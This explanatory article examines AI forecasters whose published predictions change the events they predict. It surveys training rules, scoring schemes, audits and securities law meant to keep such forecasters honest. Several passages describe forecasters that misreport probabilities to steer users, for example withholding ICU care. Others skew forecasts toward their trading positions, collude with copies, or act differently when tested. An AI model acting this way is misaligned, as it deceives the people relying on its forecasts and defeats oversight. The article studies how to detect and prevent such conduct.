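*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) turns this into a strict rule for Scientist AI, a proposed system whose core estimates probabilities and pursues no goals. Under the rule, called consequence-invariant training, the effects of a predictor's own forecasts must never feed back into its training run. The rule forbids rewards for live forecasts. It also forbids choosing between saved versions of the model by their errors after deployment, because a developer who did this could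 accidentally select a forecaster that publishes 33.3%. Developers therefore can't use a live record, usually the most convincing evidence of skill, to pick the best version.

A system's forecasts can still influence events even if training doesn't reward it for that influence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* itself raises the objection that publishing a forecast may change events in ways that make the forecast wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on Scientist AI, accepts that when any of several forecasts would come true if published, even a pure predictor in effect chooses between them.

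*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes to remove this choice by having the system give a set of values. The set is never empty, and it shrinks to the usual single number if the forecast has no influence. For the bank with three correct forecasts, an even-handed answer would have to cover 10%, 60% and 90%. Depositors would learn from it that the danger depends on them, but it's much less useful than a single number to someone who has to decide today. Nobody knows how depositors would react to such a range.

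A forecast's influence on events also makes it harder to learn from the data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that the more a system changes the world, the less it can learn from it. In the worst case, the people in the developer's data make the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite. A bank-run forecaster could then look accurate among its own subscribers and be badly wrong about everyone else.

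Stability holds up better than counterfactual training when the system has a trading position. If the training data fix both the outcomes and the prices, no forecast can change the value of a contract, so the system has no reason to distort its forecasts, however many contracts it holds. But a model that ignores its influence on prices trades badly. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and is worth 50, and each 1,000 contracts bought raise the price of the whole order by one cent. A trader that allows for this effect buys 5,000 contracts and expects to make $250, while one that ignores it keeps buying until the price reaches 50 cents and expects to make nothing.

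The main argument against training one model to both forecast and trade is that a good trader has to learn how it moves the market, but an honest forecaster must not profit from influencing the market or anything else.

### Asking for a forecast of each possible response

A central bank could ask for the chance of a run if it lends to the bank and the chance if it does not. If a forecast affects the event only through the central bank's decision, conditioning on that decision removes the influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that a correct forecast exists again if the forecaster conditions on observed facts that separate the forecast from the outcome. When the central bank rescued every bank with a forecast above 50%, no single number was correct, but "0% if rescued, 100% if not" is correct whatever the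 system publishes.

However, the central bank will choose an action after reading the forecasts, and only the forecast for that action can be scored. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who analysed this problem. A user wants a good outcome and takes whichever of two actions looks better. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

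| Forecasts for the two actions | Action the user takes | Real chance of success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | First | 50% | −0.69 |
| 20% and 25% | Second | 25% | −0.56 |

The forecaster scores higher by making the better action look worse, because the other action's failure is easier to predict. It is not penalized for the lie, since the user never tries the better action. Othman and Sandholm prove that if the user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest advice about which action is best.

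Hudson's hospital example shows how serious this could be. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, this would cut the risk from 90% to 20%. A forecaster that maximised its score would publish exactly 70%, so these patients would get no extra care and 90% would die. If it instead gave separate forecasts for each case, it would report a 90% risk without extra care and falsely report an even higher risk with it. The hospital would again withhold the care, and the forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.16 it could expect if the patients received care, because lower scores are better.

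*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues) solves the problem by having the user randomise. The user usually takes the action that looks best but gives every other action some chance, and divides the forecaster's score by the chance of the action taken. If an action has a 1% chance, its forecast counts 100 times as much when the user takes it. This extra weight offsets the action's rarity, so the forecaster can no longer improve its expected score by steering the user. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used such rules to train simulated agents, which learned to combine their separate information into decisions.

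Chen and colleagues prove that strict honesty requires giving every action some chance of being chosen, including terrible ones. The hospital would have to randomly deny extra care to some patients it expects the care to save. It could make these denials very rare, but the maximum payment it might owe the forecaster would grow without limit as they became rarer. Hudson notes that rarer actions also mean an AI system needs more training data.

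Chen and colleagues also assume that the forecaster has no outside payoffs. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if the central bank lends and a 60% chance if it does not. With 99% probability, the central bank takes the action with the lower forecast risk. To reverse the central bank's choice, the forecaster can report about 35% for both actions, with the figure for lending slightly higher. This worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.125 but raises the chance of a run by 49 percentage points. The forecaster therefore gains from lying if k, the size of its position on a run, is above about 0.26, or 260 contracts if a full Brier point is worth $1,000.

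Conditional forecasts of cause and effect address a different weakness, which is that an ordinary conditional forecast can reflect mere correlation. FutureSearch introduced them in 2026, after seeing a draft of Scott Alexander's post on Astral Codex Ten. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, the language model Claude Opus 5 gives a 62% chance of a billion-dollar AI disaster if the United States legislates a pause in frontier AI training, and 8% if it doesn't. Its reasoning was that Congress would pass a pause only after a severe shock, which would itself make large damages likely, not that a pause would cause disasters.

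FutureSearch's solution is to instruct the model to imagine that it's advising someone who will decide soon, and to forecast the result of each option, including other people's reactions. The company limits the method to decisions that a specific person is about to make and that are hard to reverse, such as awarding a grant. Its documentation, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, recommends the causal version when the user controls the condition. That version could suit a forecast conditional on a central bank's loan, but not one conditional on the choices of thousands of depositors.

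FutureSearch claims that the instructions work, based on the reasoning it has seen from the model. Individual outcomes can't show whether they do, because nobody learns what the rejected option would have led to. The instructions also tell the model that it will influence the decision, which a score-maximising forecaster would need to know. This does no harm unless a developer also trains the model on its scores for these answers.

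### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to have two or more forecasters compete. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. The user believes the most favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best.

In the two-action example, suppose one forecaster gives the first action a 20% chance of success and the other honestly gives it 50%. The user believes the honest forecaster and takes the first action. The honest forecaster's expected accuracy is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so after subtracting the other's accuracy from each, they score about +0.22 and −0.22. If both lie, the user takes the second action and both score zero, so either could gain about 0.22 by telling the truth instead.

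The general proof considers an equilibrium, a set of forecasts that no forecaster can improve on by changing its own. In any equilibrium, every forecaster expects a score of zero. The proof then rules out two kinds of lie:

- If someone made an action look better than the best action really is, the user would take an exaggerated action. Another forecaster could tell the truth about it without changing the user's choice, and would beat the exaggerator.
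- If someone made the best action look worse than it is, another forecaster could describe it honestly. The user would take it, and the honest forecaster would win.

Either lie would let someone earn more than zero, so neither can occur in equilibrium. The user therefore takes the best action and gets honest forecasts about it. Forecasts about the other actions may still be wrong. A forecaster gains no advantage by steering the user towards a predictable outcome, because that makes forecasting easier for everyone.

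Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules can achieve this without favouring particular outcomes, so a developer is unlikely to get the same protection by accident. The user can search many options by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 possible loans. But the options need to be specific, because if "lend" doesn't specify an amount, the forecasts can still influence how much the central bank lends.

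Hudson tested the zero-sum rule in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the forecaster learn from its influence on a simulated user. Without the rule, the forecaster became very accurate for the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results also stopped improving early. With the rule, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving.

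In a second experiment, zero-sum training reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned it. One version compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network and worked faster and better than removing the reward for influence. Another version compared the model with an exact copy of itself and did about as well as removing the reward. This suggests that some disagreement between the forecasters helps, although the difference between the two zero-sum versions was not statistically significant.

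The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In the earlier bank example, the chance of a run is 10% if the central bank lends and 60% if it doesn't. If one of two forecasters wrongly believes the second figure is 40%, and the central bank averages their forecasts, the other can report 100% with a loan and 60% without one. The averages are then 55% and 50%, so the central bank doesn't lend. The better-informed forecaster beats its rival by 0.04 Brier points, and nobody can test its claim of 100% because there was no loan.

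Believing the most favourable forecast prevents this trick, because the rival's honest 10% still counts. But it also means acting on the most optimistic forecast when that forecast is mistaken. If the rival wrongly thought the risk without a loan was only 5%, the central bank would not lend, whatever the other forecaster said. Hudson leaves unequal knowledge to further research and considers it less of a concern when both forecasts come from one model. However, two copies of a model also make the same mistakes, which comparing their scores can't reveal.

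Collusion is harmless as long as the scores are the only reward, since two forecasters can't both gain when their scores add up to zero. In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) shows that cooperation can even help when a user averages three or more forecasts, because honest forecasters may need to act together to outweigh a false one.

A shared trading position makes collusion profitable. If both forecasters gain from a run, they can both claim that the risk with a loan is slightly above 60%. The central bank then doesn't lend, their scores remain zero, and their contracts become more valuable. If they coordinate, this is profitable whatever the size of their position. Even if each chooses separately, neither gains by returning to the truth once k is above 0.5, because it would gain 0.25 Brier points but lose half of k on its contracts. AI traders in simulations have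 learned to cooperate without communicating, so a firm couldn't count on the forecasters not to coordinate. Two copies of one model with a shared portfolio would be especially risky.

### Rewarding the result the user wants

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a system that recommends an action and receives a reward based on how well things turn out for the user. They prove that every reward rule that reliably produces honest recommendations here amounts to giving or selling the system shares in the user's success.

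For example, a central bank could sell the system shares that each pay one dollar if a bank avoids a run. The first share is almost free, and each further share costs one cent more than the last. Suppose the system estimates that the bank has a 90% chance of avoiding a run with a loan from the central bank and a 40% chance without one. It would expect a profit of about $41 from buying 90 shares if the central bank lends, and about $8 from buying 40 shares if it doesn't. The system therefore recommends the loan, and the central bank can infer the 90% estimate from the number of shares the system buys.

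The method can elicit only the recommendation and the average result the user can expect from following it. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as how uncertain the result is, would give the system an incentive to recommend actions with predictable results. With the Brier score, it would score better on average by recommending a certain failure than an option with several possible good outcomes.

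The user also has to state exactly what counts as success. This is easy if the only goal is to avoid a bank run, but a central bank also cares about the cost of loans and whether rescues encourage banks to take more risk. Hudson objects that people often can't specify their goals well enough, and that an outcome may change what they want or whether they can report it. The method also gives the system a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, which Scientist AI is meant to avoid.

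Trading can reverse a system's incentive to give good advice. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that experts must not be able to profit from the failure of the user's project, which rules out betting against it. In the example, a system holding more than about 65 contracts that pay out in a run would do better by recommending against the loan. The central bank would have to see all of the system's holdings and forbid any that gain from a run.

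### Separating the forecaster from the trader

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes randomised decisions, correct fixed points, zero-sum scores and several other solutions as interchangeable modules. They may be interchangeable for a forecaster with no outside income. Of the solutions it lists, only Boutilier's compensation rule is designed for a forecaster with its own stake in the decision. A developer knows what positions its system holds, so it could apply this rule and make the penalty for errors steepest near the forecasts at which users change their decisions. But deducting all the system's trading gains would leave it no incentive to trade well.

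The alternative is to train two models, a forecaster that learns only from accuracy and a trader that learns from profit. The trader can read the forecasts, but nothing about its trades returns to the forecaster. Scientist AI has a similar division. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an acting system proposes installing a software update, the predictor estimates the consequences, and a separate layer checks those estimates against safety limits before allowing the update. A trading firm could put its trader's large orders through the same kind of check, with the forecaster estimating how each order might affect the price and the event.

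If the forecaster and the trader share weights (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts), training the trader on profit also changes the forecaster, and the separation fails. To prevent this, the firm can finish training the forecaster and freeze its weights before training a separate trader. Both can start as copies of the same general-purpose model, but any habits that model has learned from pursuing profit would carry over to the forecaster.

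Shared data are harder to avoid. If the trader's orders raise a price by five cents and the forecaster gives market prices a weight of 30%, the forecast rises by 1.5 percentage points even though nothing has changed at the bank. The error could also spread to forecasts about related events if they draw on a shared model. FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast* describes such a model, built from thousands of forecasts, which the company uses to keep new forecasts consistent. This should help if the earlier forecasts are sound. A firm can reduce the problem by hiding from the forecaster any prices that its own trades may have moved.

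A common owner can undo the separation without changing the weights or the data, by keeping whichever forecaster makes the trader more money. If the firm buys one contract on each bank at 37.5 cents, the price that matches an honest forecast, and holds it to settlement, a forecaster that publishes 50% earns the firm 2.5 cents more per contract than an honest one. The difference in profit would reach twice its standard error after about 3,000 banks for each forecaster, so selection by profit works far faster here than accidental selection by accuracy. If the market price follows the forecast exactly and the firm sells at once, the dishonest forecaster earns the firm 12.5 cents on the first contract.

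Profit is such a damaging training signal because it rewards a system for causing an event as well as for predicting it. The earlier methods keep a forecaster honest by ensuring that it gains nothing from changing the event or the user's decision, or by tying its gains to the user's success. Training on profit instead rewards the forecaster for any change that helps its position.

The firm can still measure whether the forecaster is more accurate than the market. It can record the market price before the forecaster answers, withhold some of the forecasts, and compare the Brier scores of the forecasts and the prices. The forecaster can't affect a price that the firm has already recorded, so subtracting the price's score from the forecaster's doesn't change which forecast would score best. The firm would also need to keep the trader from choosing which forecasts the firm publishes.

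Even complete separation of the forecaster from the trader protects only the forecast. A trader trained on profit may learn that buying contracts on a bank run raises their price, and that depositors who see the higher price withdraw their money. The forecaster could then honestly forecast a run that the firm's own trader had helped to cause.

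## How can its accuracy and its influence be tested?

Ordinary tests of accuracy compare forecasts with outcomes, so they cannot show whether a forecast helped to cause the outcome it predicted. If a firm's own trader helped to cause a bank run, an honest forecast of that run would still score well. To measure a forecast's influence, a tester has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Backtests and replays

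Trading firms usually test a system on recorded market data before risking money on it, a practice called backtesting. But the traders in that data can't react to the new system. To see what difference this makes, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, placed large orders in two artificial markets.

In one simulated market, a program replayed an hour of real share orders. Buying twice the number of shares on offer at the best price pushed the price up, but it then drifted back towards its recorded path. The other market contained 100 simple trading programs that responded to current conditions. The researchers ran each simulation with and without a large order, and the order moved the price to a new level, where it stayed.

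The experiment doesn't show how large the error in a backtest is, because the orders differed in size and simple programs may not behave like real traders. But Balch and colleagues note that the lasting effect fits existing models of price impact better. They also warn that a system trained on replays may learn to exploit price patterns that would vanish if other traders responded.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) is a replay test for prediction markets. It contains four episodes recorded from Kalshi in January 2026, on the price of bitcoin, the temperature in New York and American football. An agent starts each episode with $1,000 and can trade every five minutes at the recorded prices, with realistic fees.

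| Agent | Return | Contracts traded |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average | +1.67% | 714 |
| Random trader | −0.13% | 83 |
| Small language model (GPT-4.1 nano) | −2.77% | 2,077 |

The language model lost more than the random trader because it traded far more. It lost slightly less per contract, about 5 cents against 6. Almost all of the rule's profit came from the bitcoin episode, so the four episodes are weak evidence of which agent is best. Arora and Malpani acknowledge that the replay leaves out strategic interaction with other traders. The replay also has no readers who might change the event after seeing a forecast.

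Past events are safe for training because no forecast can change them, but for the same reason, testing on them can't measure a forecaster's influence. A system can perfectly predict how banks fared before it had readers, yet be wrong as soon as it publishes because readers act on its forecasts.

### Live tests with small stakes

A live test allows the market to react, but only if the system trades enough to affect prices. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their money. They lost an average of 1.1% on Polymarket, where they traded for a shorter time. These models are old by the standards of late 2026.

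Zhang and colleagues describe the outcomes as ground truth that "cannot be gamed". That is reasonable for accounts of this size, which they say were too small to move prices materially, but not for a system managing $10 million, which could move prices and perhaps events.

### Testing the forecast and the trading rule separately

Even if it has no influence, a forecaster can be accurate without making a profit. One that copies the market price is as accurate as the market but has no reason to trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several benchmarks in which language models gave good probabilities and still lost money. In one study it cites, training improved a model's accuracy, but the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

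Raven-Agent is a trading system for Polymarket. Its developers replayed its saved forecasts under five trading rules to find out how much depends on the rule.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| Bet $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| Bet more when the gap is larger | 58 | −55.5% |
| Bet $10 only when the gap exceeds five points | 48 | −9.3% |
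| Bet $10 after screening for risk and poor data | 42 | −4.7% |
| Use the same screening and vary the size of the bet | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but one rule for trading on them made a profit. The sample is small, and the researchers' 95% interval for the best return runs from 3.8% to 30.0%. Some contracts had not settled, so the researchers valued them at market prices. In the replay, they also assumed that larger bets would not have moved those prices.

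Trading returns are a poor substitute for a record of forecasts. Before it trades, a firm should save each forecast with the market price, as Wang and colleagues did. A tester can then score the forecasts and the trading rule separately, and later check whether the firm's positions affected what it published.

### Accurate models that do harm

A model can stay accurate while its use makes outcomes worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model to predict who will survive six months and treats only those with the best chances. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital doesn't treat them, even though radiotherapy helps them most.

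Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing ones.

| | Hospital treats everyone | Hospital follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients, is the chance that the model gives a random survivor a more favourable forecast than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With only two groups, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. When twenty more patients die, it rises from (60/100 + 60/100)/2 to (60/80 + 80/120)/2, which makes the model seem to have improved.

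A model that helps patients can also score worse as a result. Suppose that without treatment 60 of 100 high-risk patients die, compared with 40 of 100 low-risk patients. If the model leads doctors to treat the high-risk group and only 40 of them die, it has saved 20 lives, but its AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would then withdraw it.

Checking calibration gives a better warning at first. The radiotherapy model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20%. Doctors will continue to withhold radiotherapy, 20% will survive, and the model will appear well calibrated in every later check.

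Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. It can remain calibrated only if doctors treat patients as before, or if the changes in treatment make no difference. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model's error could last. If a model excludes a group of patients from a form of life support because few are likely to survive, doctors may never discover that better equipment would now save them.

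A bank-run forecaster can hide harm in the same way if it settles on 90% for the bank with three correct forecasts.

### Withholding forecasts at random

The most direct test of influence is to publish forecasts for a random selection of questions and withhold the rest. Random selection should make the two groups of questions otherwise alike, so any systematic difference in their outcomes comes from publication.

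Suppose 30% of banks suffer runs if the system publishes nothing and 37.5% do if it publishes its honest forecast. With about 320 banks in each group, the difference would be twice its standard error. Real bank runs are much rarer. If publication raised the chance of a run from 1% to 1.25%, the test would need about 14,000 banks in each group to meet the same standard.

Testers can learn more quickly from what happens before the event, such as withdrawals or changes in market prices. Suppose forecasts differ from the market price by ten points on average, publication closes a fifth of that gap within an hour, and prices otherwise move by about three points an hour. Then 18 questions in each group would be enough to detect the effect on prices. An effect on prices would not show whether publication had made the event itself more likely.

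If withholding a warning seems too dangerous, the firm can delay it. It could record all its forecasts, publish a random half at once and publish the rest a day later. Prices in the delayed group may move towards the unpublished forecasts because traders read the same news. Any additional movement in the group published at once is the effect of publication. The firm's trader would have to stay out of these markets during that day, and the test would not measure effects that take longer to appear.

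Randomisation matters because forecasts and prices often respond to the same news, which can make a forecaster look more influential than it is. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a similar error at a website that helps customers find professionals. The company randomly swapped search results, at a tolerable cost, and found that a high position attracted far fewer additional customers than the company had estimated from its earlier, non-randomised data.

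The comparison fails if publishing one forecast affects outcomes in the other group. A run on one bank may frighten customers of a bank whose forecast the firm withheld, which makes the measured effect too small. The firm could reduce this problem by randomising whole regions, but the trial would need more cases because regions differ. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar trial for medical models, which gives some carers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other carers' patients. A randomised trial is impossible for a single event, such as a crash in the Nasdaq before the end of 2030.

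### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a general measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithm. They define it as

P = the largest value, over all actions f, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all participants u

z(u) describes participant u under the firm's current algorithm, and z_f(u) describes the same participant if the firm took action f instead. The function dist measures how far apart the two are, and E is the expected value. P is the largest average change that any possible action would cause.

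In the running example, each bank is a participant and z is its chance of a run. The system now publishes 37.5%, which is correct. By publishing a different forecast, it could lower the chance of a run to 30% or raise it to 50%. The larger change is 12.5 percentage points, so P is 0.125. If the system could move its forecast by at most ten percentage points, P would be 0.02. P therefore depends on which actions the tester considers.

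An experiment with any one action gives a minimum value for P, which may be well below the true value because opposite effects cancel in an average. If publication raises the chance of a run by five points at half the banks and lowers it by five at the others, a randomised trial will show the same number of runs with publication as without it. P is still 0.05, because its definition counts the size of each change and ignores the direction. To detect such effects, a tester would have to make the comparison separately for each kind of bank.

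Hardt and colleagues prove that when P is small, a firm can gain little accuracy by steering people. A trader could still make a lot of money. If a firm holds a million contracts that each pay a dollar if an event happens, raising the chance of the event by one percentage point adds $10,000 to their expected value. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power differs from harm. A forecast that prompts a central bank to prevent bank runs has a great deal of performative power, even though it averts harm.

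Competition makes a forecaster's influence harder to measure. In one model of performative power, two firms that offer equally good services each have none, but firms that act together can regain the power of a monopoly. AI forecasters built on the same general-purpose model may publish similar numbers without any agreement. Withholding one firm's forecasts would then change little, even if the shared forecasts strongly influence readers.

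An outsider can sometimes measure performative power without the firm's help. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the power of search engines to steer people to websites, using a browser extension that rearranged volunteers' search results at random and recorded tens of thousands of clicks. A similar extension could hide forecasts from some volunteers and record how they trade. It could not measure the forecasts' effect on a bank run, which depends on what thousands of other depositors do.

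### Updates and cutoffs as natural experiments

When a firm can't or won't randomise, a software update may offer another way to test its forecasts' influence, as Zillow's updates did for the Zestimate. When a developer replaces its forecasting model, it can run the old and new models on the same information, so that news can't explain any difference between their forecasts. If market prices then move in the direction of that difference, they are probably following the forecasts. The developer would have to run both models before publishing anything, because the new forecasts could otherwise affect the old model's data.

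Researchers can also use cutoffs to measure influence. Hardt and colleagues use a study of search advertising in which a score decides which advertisement appears first. Advertisements just above and just below the cutoff should be almost equally attractive, so a jump in clicks at the cutoff measures the effect of position. Moving from second to first place added 0.0048 clicks per view, or 21% of the average for second place. If a forecasting website listed the ten banks most at risk, a researcher could compare withdrawals at the tenth and eleventh banks in the same way.

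### Do the errors favour the firm's positions?

These methods measure influence but don't show whether a firm distorts its forecasts for profit. To test for that, an auditor could compare forecasts on questions where the firm held a position with those where it held none. For each settled question, the auditor subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast. If the firm had bet against the event, the auditor reverses the sign, so a positive number always means an error that favours the firm's position. The auditor then averages these numbers to get the lean.

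Suppose a firm bets that each of 400 banks will suffer a run and publishes a 45% probability for each, and 160 of them, or 40%, do. The forecasts then lean five percentage points toward the firm's bets. For questions on which the firm has no position, the auditor assigns a direction at random, so the expected lean is zero. The number of questions needed to detect a five-point lean depends mainly on how uncertain the events are.

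| Typical chance of the event | Questions with a position, if the lean should otherwise be zero | Questions in each group, to compare the two | Questions in each group, for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 800 | 1,570 |
| 20% or 80% | 256 | 512 | 1,000 |
| 10% or 90% | 144 | 288 | 560 |

The first two columns of results give the number of questions at which a five-point lean is twice its standard error. An audit of that size would miss a real five-point lean about half the time, so the last column is the safer guide. All these figures assume independent questions. Ten contracts on the price of oil in one month provide much less information than ten separate events. With 42 trades, as in the Raven-Agent study, an auditor could detect only a lean of about 15 points or more.

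### Why honest forecasts can lean too

The audit's main problem, which a larger sample would not solve, is that even an honest firm would show the lean that the auditor is looking for. Firms bet where their forecast differs from the market price, and these are the questions on which their forecast is most likely to be wrong. Suppose an honest forecaster and the market are equally accurate and make independent errors. When the forecast is ten points above the price, the firm bets on the event, but the best guess is that the truth lies halfway between the two numbers. The forecast is then five points too high on average. Such errors can be serious. In the Raven-Agent results, betting more on larger gaps made the losses much worse.

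The auditor can reduce this bias by comparing questions with similar gaps between forecast and price. A better solution is for the firm to skip a random half of the trades it intends to make, then forecast all the questions again. The way the firm selects trades favours the same kind of error in both groups, so if the new forecasts lean more towards the firm's intended side on the questions it traded than on those it skipped, the difference comes from holding the positions. This works only if the forecaster doesn't know in advance which trades the firm will skip.

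An auditor with access to the model can also test it directly by asking the same question twice, once with a record showing that the firm gains if the event happens and once with a record showing the opposite. If repeated answers to the same question normally vary by about five points, eight questions would be enough to detect an average difference of five points between the two versions. The test would find a model whose forecasts change with the firm's holdings, but it could miss a model that behaves differently when tested, or staff who alter the forecasts afterwards.

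### What the audit can't see

When a forecast is self-fulfilling, its influence hides part of any distortion. In the running example it hides only a fifth. With the stronger response 0.125 + 0.75p, a system that publishes 90% instead of the correct 50% has moved its forecast by 40 points, but the audit finds an error of only 10 because the forecast raises the actual probability to 80%. If a system profits by choosing 90% for the bank with three correct forecasts, the audit finds no error, and only a test of influence could reveal the extra runs.

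A firm can also profit from an honest forecast. It could buy contracts, publish a correct forecast that is higher than the market price, and sell when the price rises. Its forecasts would show no bias, no matter how often it did this.

Selectively withholding forecasts is just as hard to detect from the published ones. A firm that has bet on bank runs could publish its honest forecast for every bank in danger and publish none for the safe banks.

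A complete record of the firm's forecasts, including unpublished ones, would make selective publication easy to detect. If the firm published 90% of the forecasts that favoured its positions and 60% of the others, an auditor would need only about 15 forecasts of each kind to see the difference. The record would have to show when the firm made each forecast, because the firm could also publish favourable forecasts early and hold back the rest until after it had traded. The auditor would also need a full list of the firm's holdings, because a firm with no contracts on a bank run can still profit from one by betting against the bank's shares.

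## Who should oversee it, and under what rules?

Few firms will give an auditor a full record of their forecasts and holdings unless a regulator can demand it. Regulators don't yet seem to have written rules for AI systems that publish forecasts and trade on them, but they have long experience with people who do both.

### An adviser who bought first

The leading American case is *S. E. C. v. Capital Gains Bureau*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1963. An investment adviser mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, the adviser bought shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment, then sold them at a profit when the price rose.

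This practice is called scalping. The U.S. Supreme Court held that it operates as a fraud on clients, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, could get a court order forcing the adviser to disclose it. According to Casebriefs' *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc*, a summary for law students, the SEC did not have to show that the adviser meant to deceive anyone. The Court reasoned that a conflict of interest can bias an adviser "consciously or unconsciously", and that clients need to know about it either way. This reasoning also fits a trained model, because a model can learn to favour a position without anyone planning it.

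In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Christopher Lowe could keep publishing investment newsletters even though he had a criminal record and was no longer a registered adviser. The Court reasoned that the law on investment advisers excludes bona fide financial publications of general and regular circulation. The majority avoided the free speech question, but the concurring justices relied on free speech.

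The exclusion has limits. The Court, as quoted in the Maine Legislature's notes on a securities bill, explained that Congress mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice, including publications that advisers normally send out as part of serving their clients. According to Casebriefs' *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the words "bona fide" also leave one-off tips open to regulation. The Court noted that nobody had accused Lowe of promoting shares he owned, so the case gives weaker protection to a publisher that trades on its own tips.

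### Which description fits an AI forecaster?

The same model can publish forecasts, answer customers' questions and give personal advice. FutureSearch's public list of forecasts looks like Lowe's newsletter, since every reader sees the same numbers. Its paid answers to a customer's own question look more like advice. A chatbot that knows how much a user has in the bank and tells that user whether to withdraw it is giving personal advice in the ordinary sense.

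A public forecast is therefore impersonal, like the newsletters in *Lowe*, but a forecaster that trades on it has the conflict of interest at issue in *Capital Gains*. The distinction between personal and impersonal advice is also a poor guide to the harm. It makes sense if the danger is that an adviser will exploit a client's trust. But a forecast of a bank run does the most damage when thousands of depositors read it, and would do little if given privately to one of them.

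Both cases concern securities such as shares. Contracts on events come under a different law and regulator, although a firm that expects a bank run could profit equally well from such contracts or from betting against the bank's shares.

### Rules for human analysts

Article 20 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires anyone who produces or circulates investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their own interests. Under Article 12, someone commits manipulation if they take a position in an investment, voice an opinion about it in the media and profit from the effect on its price, without properly disclosing the conflict of interest when giving the opinion.

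The American rules for stockbrokers' analysts also separate research from trading. They come from FINRA, a self-regulatory body for American brokers. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* has several parts that would bear on an AI forecaster:

- Firms must set up information barriers that protect analysts from pressure by trading staff.
- Analysts may not profit from knowing what a report will say before its readers have had a reasonable chance to act on it. They also may not trade against their own latest recommendation, except in financial hardship.
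- A report must disclose any financial interest the analyst has in the company, including a bet against it. It must also disclose if the firm owns 1% or more of a class of the company's shares.
- A firm that helped to sell a company's first public shares must generally wait at least ten days before publishing research on it, unless there is significant news.
- A firm that stops covering a company must tell its customers and, if practicable, issue a final report.

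The last duty would help deter a forecaster from withholding honest forecasts that would hurt its position. But the 1% threshold counts only shares the firm owns. If a firm bets against a bank's shares and then forecasts a run on the bank, only a general duty to disclose other material conflicts seems to apply.

Copying the rule unchanged would also create a bad incentive. When a firm sets an analyst's pay, it must consider how closely the analyst's recommendations match the later performance of the shares. That is sensible for an analyst with little influence on prices. But a forecaster that moves prices could bring them closer to its forecasts by publishing, so a developer who selected models by this measure would favor those with more influence on prices.

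The rule is also hard to apply to models because it calls for research that reflects analysts' "truly held opinions". Markets Media describes a related SEC rule, Regulation AC, under which analysts certify that their reports express their real views. Nobody can make that certification for a model. A firm could instead certify that the published number is the model's unaltered output, and an auditor could check this against a log.

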